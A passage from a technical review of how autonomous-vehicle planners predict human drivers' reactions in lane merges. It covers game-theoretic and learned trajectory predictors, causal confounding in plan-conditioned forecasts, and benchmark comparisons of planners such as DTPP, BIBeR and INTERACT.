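| Risk-seeking | −0.05 | 13% |

A small early movement by the AV is therefore enough to make the risk-averse driver yield, while the risk-seeking driver yields only with strong evidence that the AV is coming. The calculation fails for extreme values of θ because the cost becomes infinite.

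Chandra and colleagues estimate θ from an aggressiveness score, computed from speeding, overtaking, weaving and lane changes over 5 seconds. In simulated merges, the planner recognised aggressive drivers, yielded to them and kept a greater distance. When it treated every driver as risk-neutral, its error in the minimum distance between the cars was 10 per cent larger. In a user study, 26 of 27 people could tell which of two simulated cars was the aggressive one.

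The team linked aggressiveness with θ by generating trajectories with the risk model at values from −5 to 5 and scoring each one, so the link is a property of the model. A person who weaves through traffic may be late or may expect others to brake. Neither driver need be risk-seeking, and each might respond differently to a merging AV.

### Do people play these games?

In the most direct test on recorded traffic, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020, *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*) compared 25 game-theoretic models with 43,765 decisions by 3,913 road users at a busy urban intersection, focusing on left turns across traffic and right turns on a red light. For each turning vehicle, they set up a new game every second, covering the next 5 seconds. Each driver chose a manoeuvre, such as turning or waiting, and then a trajectory for it.

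Some of the models used quantal level-k reasoning. Others used a Nash equilibrium with errors, in which drivers usually follow their equilibrium strategy and deviate less often the more it would reduce their payoff. The model that fit best used pure Nash equilibria with errors and assumed that drivers judge one another's manoeuvres by a typical trajectory and the extreme ones that the lane and speed limits allow.

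The result favours equilibrium over level-k reasoning, at least at this site. However, drivers at an intersection can use traffic signals and priority rules to judge which equilibrium to expect, and they have fewer such cues at a contested merge. The situation also significantly affected how well each model performed. All 25 models were games, so the comparison cannot show that a game predicts drivers better than a model that is not a game.

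*A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem* (2021) reports much less equilibrium play in a laboratory game about two cars that meet on a road wide enough for one. Only two strategies, "careful" and "aggressive", could be part of a Nash equilibrium, and most participants followed neither. This test was stricter than Sarkar and Czarnecki's, which allowed for errors in each decision, because it required a person's whole strategy to match an equilibrium.

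People might also approximate an equilibrium with simple habits. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025) uses a driving heuristic that comes close to the equilibrium of a lane-changing game without solving the game. After calibration on trajectories from an experiment on a circular road, the heuristic reproduced nearly all the traffic patterns in another experiment with varying numbers of cars. This supports the heuristic as a model of traffic flow, but reproducing patterns such as stop-and-go waves is little evidence that it can predict who yields in a merge.

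Evidence-accumulation models explain the same behaviour without treating it as a game. In these models, the driver gathers noisy evidence, such as how quickly a gap is closing, and acts once the total passes a threshold. In the merge, q would depend on how long the AV has been visibly moving towards the lane, so a slow approach would give the human more time to react. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of these models, found that few studies had tested them on new data. Four publications predicted observations withheld from the fitting, and three applied an already fixed model to an independent dataset.

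## Learned trajectory prediction and conditioning on the car's own plan

The IDM, the reward models and the game-theoretic models all assume something about how people decide, whereas a learned predictor is trained on recordings of traffic. Engineers collect short scenes in which they know what happened next, and train a neural network to give the recorded futures as high a probability as possible. The network needs no theory of why a driver brakes, but it learns only from situations in the recordings.

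### Several futures with probabilities

In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 19 million scenes from the AV developer Waymo, equal to 18 years of continuous driving. Its inputs are each road user's recent position, velocity, acceleration and heading, the lane markings as a set of points, and whether each vehicle is parked or signalling. It forecasts the movements of up to 20 vehicles over the next 15 seconds.

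One forecast per vehicle would not be enough. If a driver is equally likely to brake or to keep going, the average of the two is a driver who half brakes, which may never happen. The network therefore produces 287 candidate trajectories, gives each one a probability π, and surrounds each predicted position with a bell-shaped margin of error N:

p(future) = sum over candidates k of π_k × product over times t of N_k(position at t)

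During training, the algorithm finds the candidate that ends closest to the recorded trajectory, raises its probability and moves it towards the recording. In the merge, q is the total probability of the candidates in which the human keeps going.

A common score for predictors barely depends on the probabilities they assign, because it counts only the error of the best of the six most probable candidates. A network that includes both "brakes" and "goes" among its six gets the same score whether it gives "goes" 2 per cent or 20 per cent, though the AV should enter in the first case and wait in the second. Tolstaya and colleagues mainly use an error that weights each candidate by its probability, which is closer to what a planner needs.

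### Marginal and joint prediction

A marginal prediction is a forecast for one vehicle made without reference to what the AV will do. Many networks make a separate forecast for each vehicle, and these may be inconsistent with each other. For example, two cars meet where parked vehicles narrow the street, and in the recordings each goes first half the time. A marginal predictor correctly gives each car a 50 per cent chance of going first. A planner that treats the two forecasts as independent assigns a 25 per cent chance to both cars going and another 25 per cent to both waiting, although neither happened in the recordings. Fan and Han (2026), in *Hi-FLoop*, give this as a reason to evaluate whole scenes as well as single trajectories.

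Joint prediction assigns probabilities to futures of the whole scene, such as "the first car goes and the second waits". With 300 possible destinations per car, two cars have 90,000 combinations and three have 27 million. A method that needs less computation forecasts each car separately (marginal prediction) and discards the pairs of forecasts that collide. *M2I* (2022) argues that a pair can be collision-free and still wrong, for example when a turning driver would slow down to keep a safe distance.

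Joint prediction is also harder. Fan and Han's model produces eight futures for each scene. Its average position error over 8 seconds was 0.88 metres when each road user was compared with the future that fitted that road user best, but 2.05 metres when a single future had to fit everyone in the scene.

### Next-token models and diffusion models

Two kinds of network now produce most joint forecasts. SMART, the predictor that both Distelzweig and colleagues and Mustafa and colleagues use, is a next-token model. It represents motion as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of trajectory from a fixed list, much as a language model represents text as a sequence of word fragments. At each step, the network gives every vehicle a probability for each token on the list, based on the map and on what all the vehicles have done up to that point. The software draws one token at random for each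 vehicle, moves the vehicles accordingly and repeats:

p(all motion) = product over steps t and vehicles n of p(token of n at t | all tokens before t, map)

Vehicles move independently within a step, but from the next step on each can react to what the others did. During training, the network receives the recorded motion up to the current step. In a rollout it receives its own earlier output instead, so small errors build up. Fan and Han describe a correction called CAT-K, which continues training on the network's own rollouts. At each step, CAT-K picks from the most probable tokens the one that brings the vehicle closest to its recorded position.

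A planner estimates q from such a model by running many rollouts and counting how often the human keeps going. Small samples make this unreliable. If the true q is 4 per cent, there is a 27 per cent chance that the human keeps going in none of 32 rollouts. Shortcuts in the sampling can also remove rare behaviour. Mustafa and colleagues save computation by drawing only from the K most probable tokens at each step. Suppose the network gives the human an 80 per cent chance of braking, 17 per cent of easing off and 3 per cent of holding speed. With K = 2, no rollout will show the human holding speed. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, also warn that next-token models can lose diversity because common patterns of motion dominate, even without this truncation.

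Diffusion models generate the whole future at once. As Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MDG*, explain, training begins with the recorded future x of all the vehicles and mixes in random noise:

noisy future = √α × x + √(1 − α) × noise

The recording is almost intact when α is near 1 and almost entirely noise when α is near 0. The network learns to recover the recording from mixtures at every noise level. To make a forecast, the software starts from pure noise, which the network removes in stages until a plausible scene is left. This handles continuous motion more naturally than a list of tokens, but the repeated stages are slow and the result is difficult to control in detail. Huang, Zhou and colleagues give each vehicle and each moment its own noise level, which lets their model make a forecast in a single stage.

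### Where the models stand on Waymo's benchmark

Waymo's *Sim Agents* benchmark is a public test of joint prediction. Given one second of motion, a model must produce 32 joint futures, each covering the next 8 seconds for every road user in the scene. Scoring uses ten features, including speed, collisions, distance to the nearest road user and distance to the road edge. For each feature, the scoring software estimates a distribution from the 32 futures and calculates how probable the recorded value is under it. A weighted average across the features gives a realism score between 0 and 1. The dataset has 486,995 training scenes, according to *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026). Waymo is not holding a formal competition in 2026, but its *Challenges* page lists the leaderboards as still open.

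The leading models have almost the same score. In March 2026, *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart) reported 0.7865 for a diffusion model that also uses laser-scanner data. DecompGAIL, which adds reinforcement learning after imitation, scored 0.7864. SMART-R1, a version of SMART with similar extra training, scored 0.7858, and the original SMART scored 0.7814. The choice between tokens and diffusion therefore makes little difference to this score.

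The benchmark compares simulated futures with the one future that happened. It does not test how drivers would have responded to a merge that nobody made, so a high score does not show that a model predicts q correctly. A high realism score does not guarantee safe driving either. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared a fine-tuned SMART model with policies trained by driving among copies of themselves. SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755 against 0.725 for the best of those policies, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks.

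### Forecasts for one candidate plan

Plan-conditioned prediction forecasts the motion of other vehicles given one candidate plan of the AV. Recordings contain no candidate plans, so Tolstaya and colleagues use a vehicle's recorded future instead. For each training scene, they pick one vehicle at random and treat it as the AV. In 95 per cent of the scenes, the network receives that vehicle's recorded future as an extra input while it predicts the others. In the remaining 5 per cent it does not, so it also learns to make marginal predictions. When the AV is driving, the planner supplies a candidate plan in place of the recorded future.

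With future information as an extra input, the network's probability-weighted error fell by 10 per cent, from 3.49 to 3.14 metres. Tolstaya and colleagues take this as clear confirmation that the network uses that information to predict better. They also measure how strongly two vehicles interact by how much information the future of one gives about the future of the other. That measure is symmetric, so it has the same value whether the merging car caused the other driver to brake or the other driver's braking caused the car to merge. The 10 per cent improvement doesn't show which car influenced the other either, and a planner needs to know this.

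### Observing a merge and forcing one

The merge example with fixed payoffs assumed that 99 drivers in 100 brake for a car that enters their lane. An estimate of this figure from recordings would count only the merges that drivers chose to make, and they made that choice partly based on what they saw the other car doing.

Suppose half of the drivers in the main lane leave room for a merging car. Recorded drivers merge in 90 per cent of cases when there is room and in 5 per cent when there is none. Drivers who left room always yield, and the others yield 60 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens in 1,000 encounters.

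| | Driver left room | Driver left no room | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Recorded merges | 450 | 25 | 475 |
| Drivers who yielded to a recorded merge | 450 | 15 | 465 |
| Drivers who would yield if the AV always merged | 500 | 300 | 800 |

In the recordings, the other driver yielded to 465 of the 475 merging cars (97.9 per cent). If the AV merges regardless of what the other driver did, only 80 per cent yield. The chance of not yielding is then 20 per cent instead of 2.1 per cent, which is above the 4 per cent threshold at which waiting becomes the better choice. A planner that uses the recorded figure calculates a value of −2.1 for entering and −4 for waiting, so the AV enters, although the true value of entering is −20.

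The network has not made an error about the recordings. It correctly answers the question "given that a car merged, how often did the other driver yield?", and the planner needs the answer to "if this car merges, how often will the other driver yield?" Judea Pearl's theory of causality writes the merge in the second question as do(merge), which means that someone sets the action from outside instead of letting it depend on the situation:

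P(yields | merge) = P(room | merge) × 1 + P(no room | merge) × 0.6 = 0.947 + 0.053 × 0.6 = 0.979

P(yields | do(merge)) = P(room) × 1 + P(no room) × 0.6 = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

The only difference is the probability that the other driver has left room. A recorded merge is strong evidence that the other driver had left room, but an AV does not create room by deciding to merge.

The two answers agree when the predictor's input contains everything that influenced both the merge and the response. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) states this condition for predictive models in general, and adds that the data must cover the relevant actions and states. If the input to the network in the example includes whether the other driver left room, the network predicts 100 per cent yielding with room and 60 per cent without. The AV then enters only when there is room and loses 2 points on average. The error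 therefore depends on what is missing from the input. A human driver may have noticed a nod or a flash of headlights that the sensors did not record. Or the other driver may have made room a second after the forecast began, so the information was not yet available to anyone.

### The test for advance knowledge

A network that receives the AV's whole plan can predict the human driver's behaviour as if the driver knew that plan in advance. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) analysed this problem in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*. They use the title term for the forecast that a planner needs, in which the human reacts only to what the AV has done up to each moment.

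Tang and colleagues showed the difference with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human's car travels at 8 m/s and the AV at 5 m/s. Both normally follow a version of the IDM with random variation, in which the car that would arrive later gives way. Using 10,000 simulated trials, they estimated in two ways how the human responds if the AV instead accelerates at 5 m/s² up to 10 m/s. If the human held a steady speed, both cars would then reach the crossing point within about an eighth of a second of each other. When they selected the trials in which the AV happened to move like this, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When they made the AV move like this, the human sometimes did not yield, and those who did yield began braking much later. In the selected trials, the AV had mostly been able to keep accelerating because the human had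 already slowed.

Researchers cannot rerun a recorded scene, so Tang and colleagues used an indirect test. The AV's motion between 2 and 6 seconds from now cannot affect what the human does in the next 2 seconds. If knowing that later motion improves the forecast for the first 2 seconds, the network must be using it as evidence about the human. They divided the AV's future into three 2-second parts and calculated the Shapley value of each, which is the average improvement from adding one piece of information, taken over every combination of the other pieces.

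Tang and colleagues applied the test to Trajectron++, a leading predictor at the time, on the nuScenes dataset. The first 2 seconds of the AV's plan reduced the average error by 1.5 centimetres. The two later parts, which should have contributed nothing, reduced it by 0.5 and 0.4 centimetres. They contributed because the network used a summary of the whole plan to help determine which type of behaviour to predict for the human. When Tang and colleagues blocked that input, the contributions of the later parts fell to zero.

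These effects are small in absolute terms and varied widely between scenes. Most recorded scenes involve little interaction, so an average over all of them is a poor measure of the error in a contested merge. The effect on model selection was clearer. Compared with a network that had no plan as input, the original improved a likelihood score by 13.4 per cent and the corrected version by 4.8 per cent, while the average position errors were nearly the same. A benchmark that ranked the two by likelihood would have picked the original, which was less safe to plan with. Tang and colleagues therefore propose that benchmarks include only models whose Shapley values for later motion are close to zero.

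### Forecasting one step at a time

Tang and colleagues' other suggested remedy is to train a joint predictor for all the vehicles, including the AV, and then impose the AV's plan on it during a rollout. *Multiple Futures Prediction* (2019) had already done this in its "hypothetical rollouts". It draws the other drivers' intentions from the past alone and lets each driver react to the AV's imposed motion step by step. Waymo's benchmark now requires a similar structure, in which the AV and the other road users each respond only to what has already happened. Waymo requires this so that other software can take over the AV without changes to the rest of the model.

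Next-token models suit this method. Distelzweig and colleagues let SMART draw a token for every vehicle, then overwrite the AV's token with the one from the candidate plan before the next step, which needs no retraining. They call this exact conditioning on the plan, but in Tang and colleagues' terms it is an intervention, which is what a planner should want. Exact conditioning would also give more weight to the rollouts in which the network itself would have chosen the AV's tokens, which are the ones where the human made room.

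In the example, suppose the driver leaves room or not in the first second, the AV enters in the second, and the driver yields or not in the third. A network that receives the whole plan at once predicts a 94.7 per cent chance that the driver leaves room in the first second, before the AV has moved, and a 97.9 per cent chance that the driver yields. A step-by-step rollout samples "room" half the time, overwrites the AV's motion with "enter", and then samples the driver's response, which gives the correct 80 per cent chance of yielding.

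Diffusion models need more care. If a model denoises all time steps of the other drivers' motion together while holding the AV's whole plan fixed, the last second of the plan can influence the other drivers' first second of motion unless the designers block that influence.

Forecasting step by step does not help when the missing information never appears in anyone's motion. Suppose the driver signals "room" with a nod. The rollout has no token for a nod, so after the AV enters, the network can only use the general pattern that drivers yielded to 97.9 per cent of recorded merges. It would pass the test by Tang and colleagues because it makes no use of later motion, but it would still put q at 2.1 per cent instead of 20. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues more generally that adding an action to a model's input does not by itself identify how the world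 would respond to an action nobody chose, and that researchers should state the assumptions behind any stronger claim. A direct measurement would need AVs that merge regardless of what the other driver has done, and Tang and colleagues consider such experiments expensive and dangerous.

### Unusual manoeuvres and the planner's search

Even a model with the right causal structure needs examples. The 1,000 encounters contain only 25 merges without room, and the other driver yielded in 15 of them. The resulting estimate of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. More recordings would narrow it, but only if recorded drivers sometimes attempt such merges. People avoid manoeuvres that they expect to fail, so recordings contain the fewest examples of the plans for which a wrong forecast does most harm. Distelzweig and colleagues note that driving data consists mostly of lane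 keeping, with few interactive situations. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) reports that simple imitation of such data can fail to capture interactive behaviour, which often leads to safety-critical failures in closed-loop simulation.

Searching for the plan with the best predicted outcome makes these gaps worse, because the network's mistakes can make a bad plan look good. Suppose the AV has 100 unusual ways of entering the lane, each with a true q of 20 per cent, and the network has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly putting q below the 4 per cent threshold for any one of them. If the mistakes are independent, a planner that considers all 100 will find at least one that wrongly looks safe 87 per cent of the time. Similar plans tend to produce similar mistakes, which lowers that figure, but the planner also repeats the search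 several times a second.

Tang and colleagues recommend adding a detector for plans unlike those in the training data, so that the planner cannot exploit the network's errors on them. In the merge, such a detector would make the AV behave more like the recorded drivers, who rarely entered without room.

Distelzweig and colleagues limit the search in another way. They use the network to make one forecast per candidate plan, then penalise the optimiser in proportion to the average distance between its trajectory and that plan. They assume that other drivers react to the general intention behind a manoeuvre and not to its exact path, so the forecast should remain valid for nearby trajectories. The penalty does not ensure that the original candidate resembles anything in the recordings.

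*Outcome-Aware Agents* suggests having the predictor learn a separate mechanism for each variable, such as how a driver's braking depends on the gap and the closing speed. The predictor can then combine mechanisms learned from different scenes to predict the result of a manoeuvre that appears in none of them. According to the paper, this should help most when data are scarce and the planner considers actions unlike those in training. A contested merge meets both conditions, though the model would still have to include whatever made the recorded drivers decide to merge.

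## Planners that search over predicted reactions

A planner that uses plan-conditioned prediction must choose which plans to run through the predictor, how many reactions to sample for each, and how to compare the results, all within a fraction of a second.

### Who adapts to whom

*The Integration of Prediction and Planning in Deep Learning Automated Driving Systems* (Hagedorn, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) sorts planners by the order in which they predict and plan, which determines who adapts to whom. The table applies four of these types to the merge with fixed payoffs.

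| Type | Who adapts | Decision in the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Human leader | Only the AV | Wait, because drivers keep going 90% of the time |
| Robot leader | Only the others | Enter, and expect the human to brake |
| Joint | Everyone, towards a shared objective | Enter, because the total loss is 2 instead of 4 |
| Co-leader | Each to the other | Enter if fewer than 4% of drivers would keep going when the AV enters |

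The human-leader type is predict-then-plan, meaning it forecasts what the human will do and then plans around that forecast. A joint planner goes wrong when the human does not share its objective, since a driver who cares only about their own time has no reason to lose 2 points so that the AV can save 4. The co-leader type correctly compares plans by the human's predicted reaction to each, but it needs a forecast for every plan it considers.

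In *Contingencies from Observations*, Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021) built an early co-leader planner, in which the AV's later actions depend on what the other drivers do in the meantime. They also designed interactive scenarios in a driving simulator, in which planners that fixed all their actions in advance failed.

Researchers disagree about which planners belong in this group. The paper on BIBeR, one of the designs below, classifies DTPP as a co-leader. Mustafa and colleagues object that planners like DTPP still make the AV a leader, because in each forecast the AV acts and the others respond. They argue that this can make the planner too aggressive.

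### DTPP: a tree of plans and reactions

DTPP builds on a method by Chen, Karkus and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models*. They divide the next few seconds into stages and construct two trees. One holds segments of motion that the AV could drive, each continuing from a segment in the stage before. The other holds the possible reactions of the surrounding traffic, with a probability for each. The planner computes the expected cost V of each pair of segment and reaction, starting from the last stage and working backwards:

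V(segment, reaction) = cost of this stage + minimum over next segments of [sum over next reactions of P(next reaction) × V(next segment, next reaction)]

The AV chooses its next segment after it has seen the reaction to the current one, so the formula includes the full value of edging forward. In the merge with a 10 per cent chance that the human keeps going, edging has a cost of 1.4, the same as in the earlier calculation with beliefs.

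Huang, Karkus and colleagues (2023), in *DTPP*, made this search faster and replaced the hand-written cost function with a learned one. Each cycle works as follows:

1. A network reads the scene once, including the last 2 seconds of motion of ten nearby vehicles.
2. The planner draws up to 30 segments for the next 3 seconds, along up to three paths and at various target speeds.
3. The predictor forecasts the other vehicles' response to all of these segments in parallel.
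4. The cost function scores the segments, and the planner keeps the best five.
5. The planner extends each of the five with six further segments, which run to 8 seconds, and predicts and scores again.
6. The AV starts on the first segment of the best sequence.

A planning cycle takes 98 milliseconds, compared with 599 milliseconds for a version that processes the scene again for every plan. The forecast for any moment uses only the part of the plan up to that moment, so it avoids the advance knowledge of the plan that Tang and colleagues tested for.

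The cost function is a weighted sum of ten features, with weights that change with the scene. Four features describe the AV's own motion, one is a hand-written penalty for closeness, and a network learns the other five from the relative positions and speeds of the vehicles. Training uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which adjusts the cost until the candidate plan closest to what the human driver did becomes the most probable. The algorithm trains the predictor at the same time.

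Conditioning DTPP's forecasts on the AV's plan raised its score from 84.1 to 89.8 out of 100 on 200 nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic, even though it slightly increased the forecasts' average error over 8 seconds, the usual measure of accuracy, from 1.05 to 1.18 metres. PDM-Closed, which uses constant-velocity forecasts, scored 91.5 on the same scenes.

DTPP forecasts only one response to each plan. It therefore ignores a small chance that the human keeps going, as the first version of MPDM did, and enters when it should wait. It also gives no value to edging forward to find out what the human will do, because it predicts only one reaction. Huang and colleagues leave forecasts with several outcomes to future work.

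The training data cause another problem, because each recorded scene shows only the response to the plan the human driver carried out. Chen and colleagues note that nobody knows the true response to other plans. DTPP compares its forecast with the recording only for the candidate closest to the human's plan. For the other candidates, the only training signal is that their cost should be higher than that of the human's plan. The network can achieve this by forecasting reactions that make those candidates look bad, whether or not drivers would react that way.

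### BIBeR: reweighting predicted trajectories

A planner can also start from ordinary marginal predictions and add the interaction afterwards. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, do this with BIBeR, short for Bayesian Iterative Best Response. The planner goes through rounds of best responses, like the game solvers described earlier, but the modelled drivers do not compute new trajectories. Each surrounding vehicle has a fixed list of five, which come with probabilities from a marginal predictor called LAformer. The AV has 128 candidates, all equally likely at the start. In each round, the planner shifts probability within every list:

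new weight = old weight × exp(c × reward)

probability = weight × original probability, rescaled so that each list adds up to 1

The reward penalises a trajectory that collides with or comes too close to the other vehicles' trajectories, and the penalty grows with the weight of those trajectories. Only the AV earns a reward for progress and comfort. A modelled human therefore gains nothing by holding their place in the lane, and the probability that they go would fall to zero without the original forecast. The factor c is the planner's confidence in the updated forecast for that vehicle.

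Suppose the predictor gives the human in the merge a 90 per cent chance of going, and that in every round going earns −1 and yielding earns 0. The table shows the probability of going after ten rounds, the number of rounds BIBeR uses.

| Confidence c | Chance the human keeps going | AV's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | Enter |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | Wait |
| 0.2 | 55% | Wait |

Five rounds at c = 1 also give 5.7 per cent, because the result depends only on the product of c, the reward and the number of rounds. The final probability therefore depends on settings an engineer chose and is not an estimate of how often drivers yield. In the BIBeR team's tests, however, the scores hardly changed after the second round.

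The planner calculates c with Bayes' rule, as other planners do for a driver's policy:

c = P(motion | updated forecast) × old c / [P(motion | updated forecast) × old c + P(motion | original forecast) × (1 − old c)]

If the updated forecast shows the human braking but the human's car keeps its speed, c falls and the planner returns nearly to predict-then-plan. For example, if c starts at 0.5 and each of five observations of the driver's motion is 1.65 times as likely under the original forecast as under the updated one, c drops to 0.08. The chance of going after ten rounds is then 81 per cent.

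This safeguard works only after the two forecasts have begun to differ. A car that brakes at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second ends up 1 centimetre behind where it would have been without braking, so at the start of a merge there is almost no evidence about which forecast is right. In simulation, the confidence term improved the TTC score, especially in lane changes, and had no consistent effect on the other parts of the score.

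In BIBeR, the order of the updates matters much more than the reward weights. BIBeR updates the AV first, so the other vehicles tend to adapt to it. Updating the AV last made the system behave more like predict-then-plan and significantly lowered its score. The engineer therefore decides who leads by choosing the order, much as in a leader-follower game.

BIBeR also scored higher on interPlan with marginal predictions (55.6) than with joint ones (49.4). The paper's explanation is that joint predictions already fix who goes first, which leaves little for the game to decide. However, the two kinds of prediction came from different networks, so part of the gap may be due to differences in network quality.

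### INTERACT: one forecast per driving intent

INTERACT, by Distelzweig and colleagues, separates the choice of manoeuvre from its exact execution. The planner keeps five candidates, starting with the best and repeatedly adding the one furthest from those already picked. These candidates, called anchors, each represent an intent such as "change lane early and fast". SMART then forecasts the surrounding traffic once for each anchor.

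An optimiser refines each anchor against its own forecast with the cross-entropy method. It tries 24 random variations of the AV's steering and acceleration, keeps the best six, and centres the next 24 on their average. After ten such rounds, it returns the best plan it has found. The quantity it maximises is

score of the plan against the anchor's forecast − λ × average distance between the plan and the anchor

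The penalty creates a trust region, an area around the anchor in which the planner relies on the forecast. With λ at 0.1, a plan that averages 1 metre from its anchor loses 0.1 points from its score, which is modelled on nuPlan's.

Suppose an anchor enters the lane 3 seconds from now, and the forecast shows the driver behind slowing to make room. If the optimiser finds that entering after 2 seconds gives more progress, the driver in the forecast will still slow on the old schedule, so the earlier entry looks safer than it is. When Distelzweig and colleagues set λ to zero, progress on Test14-hard rose by 4 points, but the share of scenes with an acceptable TTC fell by 6.3 points there and by 6.7 points on the lane-change scenes of interPlan. At λ = 0.5, progress fell and safety did not improve.

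If an anchor leads to a collision in its own forecast, the planner removes the penalty by setting λ to zero, so that the optimiser can steer out of the conflict. The planner then relies on the forecast for plans far from the anchor for which SMART made it, in a situation that is already dangerous.

INTERACT also draws only one random rollout per anchor. If the human would refuse to yield in 10 per cent of cases, the simulated driver makes room in nine rollouts out of ten, and the planner then scores entering as if the human were certain to yield. A new rollout in the next cycle may include a refusal, but the AV could already be moving over.

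Speed is another limitation. nuPlan requires a new plan every 100 milliseconds, and DTPP barely meets that limit. BIBeR took 257 milliseconds with ten rounds. INTERACT's components take about 236 milliseconds in total even when all the anchors run in parallel, and SMART accounts for 172 of those.

### Sampling several reactions to each plan

The planner by Mustafa and colleagues, from August 2026, addresses the problem of relying on a single forecast. It uses model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which creates many candidate plans by adding random changes to the previous plan, scores them, and averages them with weights that fall exponentially as the cost rises. To save time, the planner groups similar candidates, and SMART generates one set of several possible futures for the surrounding vehicles per group.

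The cost of a plan includes the estimated probability of a collision, plus an extra penalty if that probability exceeds a limit. The planner has no separate reward for probing. If drifting towards the lane makes most of the predicted drivers yield, the estimated risk falls, and so does the plan's cost. This rewards the AV for influencing the driver more than for learning about them, because each candidate plan is a fixed sequence of actions and the AV can respond to what it learns only by planning again.

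The team compared the full planner with four simpler versions that used the same predictor and optimiser. The table shows the results for on-ramp merges, with 20 runs per planner and simulated drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative.

| Planner | Collisions | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 0% | 8.3 s |
| Forecasts that ignore the AV's plan | 10% | 11.5 s |
| Forecasts conditioned only on the AV's previous plan | 25% | 7.8 s |
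| One most likely reaction per plan | 20% | 7.5 s |
| Several reactions with fixed probabilities | 15% | 9.1 s |

All three simpler conditioned planners collided more often than the one that ignored the AV's influence, because they overestimated how likely the approaching driver was to yield. The planner with one reaction per plan is a reconstruction of DTPP's approach, not DTPP itself.

The samples are small. With no collisions in 20 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as 14 per cent, and even with the lenient payoffs used here, a merge is worth attempting only if that rate is below 4 per cent. For merges into an adjacent lane, the study reports success rates of 75 per cent for the full planner and 56.25 per cent for two of the others. A rate of 56.25 per cent is impossible with 20 runs but possible with 16.

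The method also seems to count probabilities twice. SMART draws the futures in proportion to their probability, and the planner then weights each one by its probability again. If there are only two possible futures and the one in which the human keeps going has a probability of 10 per cent, it gets a weight of about 1.2 per cent. A planner that applied the 4 per cent threshold would enter when it should wait.

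### Planners with perfect forecasts

*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* replaced each planner's own forecasts with the true futures, or with nothing, to test whether planners fail mainly because their forecasts are wrong. If they do, the true futures should help a great deal. The table shows scores with reactive traffic for DTPP, DIPP and GameFormer. DIPP forecasts the traffic and then optimises the AV's plan around the forecast. GameFormer predicts all vehicles together over several levels of reasoning, and here DIPP's optimiser refines GameFormer's plan.

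| Planner | Validation set: own forecasts | Validation set: perfect | interPlan: own forecasts | interPlan: perfect | interPlan: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 68.2 | 64.0 | 37.3 | 25.1 | 21.7 |
| DIPP | 77.7 | 79.0 | 21.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 |
| GameFormer + DIPP | 81.0 | 81.2 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 13.2 |

Perfect forecasts made almost no difference on the validation set and lowered every score on interPlan. The planners usually did even worse without forecasts, so they did use them to some extent. DTPP had fewer collisions on interPlan with perfect forecasts, but its total score fell by 12 points.

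One likely reason is that DTPP learned its cost function together with its own forecasts, so the cost function is tuned to the errors in those forecasts and can give poor results when the errors disappear. The study does not test this explanation and instead looks for a cause that all the planners share.

A planner of this kind can only choose among its candidate plans, so if none of them changes lane, even a perfect forecast cannot get the AV into the next lane. PDM-Closed follows its lane, and increasing its candidates from 15 to 60 raised its interPlan score only from 41.9 to 43.0. SPDM, a version that adds candidates leading into neighbouring lanes, scored 63.7 with 60 candidates. Although SPDM assumes that every other vehicle keeps its present speed and direction, it scored higher on interPlan than BIBeR and INTERACT did in their own studies.

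### What conditioning adds

INTERACT allows a fairer test, because its candidates already include lane changes and only the forecasts vary. Distelzweig and colleagues ran it on 30 lane-change scenes from interPlan and on Test14-hard, which contains, for each nuPlan scene type, the 20 scenes where PDM-Closed scored worst.

| Forecasts | Test14-hard | interPlan lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned on the AV's plan | 85.35 | 89.07 |
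| Learned, but ignoring the plan | 85.49 | 84.71 |
| Constant velocity | 84.11 | 85.28 |

Conditioning the forecasts on the AV's plan made almost no difference on Test14-hard. On the lane changes, it raised the score by 4.36 points compared with learned forecasts that ignored the plan and by 3.79 compared with constant velocity. This is what one would expect if conditioning matters only when the AV needs someone to make room. Removing the anchors lowered the score much more, by 13.35 points on Test14-hard and 12.19 on the lane changes.

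However, the test had only 30 scenes, so a single scene going from full marks to zero would change the average by 3.3 points, almost as much as the whole benefit of conditioning. No version of the planner caused a collision in these scenes, and most of the difference came from slower progress. The published averages do not show whether conditioning gave a consistent small gain in many scenes, which would be better evidence, or a large gain in one. SMART also samples at random, so repeating the test could give a different gap.

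The IDM, a rule-based model, drives the other cars in the tests, and this affects the comparison. On Test14-hard, BIBeR scored 79.57 when it relied on learned predictions alone and 83.00 when it first used constant-velocity forecasts to filter out unsafe plans. BIBeR reports that over the next tenth of a second, constant velocity predicts IDM cars more accurately than LAformer, which learned from human drivers. SPDM, which has no game, scored 80.75, so BIBeR's model of interaction did not help without the filter.

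Which of the two planners scored higher on the lane-change scenes depended on the model controlling the other cars. With IDM drivers, SPDM scored 84.1 and BIBeR without the filter scored 81.2. With SMART, SPDM scored 63.4 and BIBeR 70.0. This 6.6-point gap again corresponds to only two scenes.

IDM traffic also hides the weakness of planners that consider one reaction per plan. IDM has no random element, so the same AV motion in the same scene always produces the same response, and one correct forecast covers every outcome. A planner can therefore ignore a 6 per cent chance of refusal without scoring worse in such a test.

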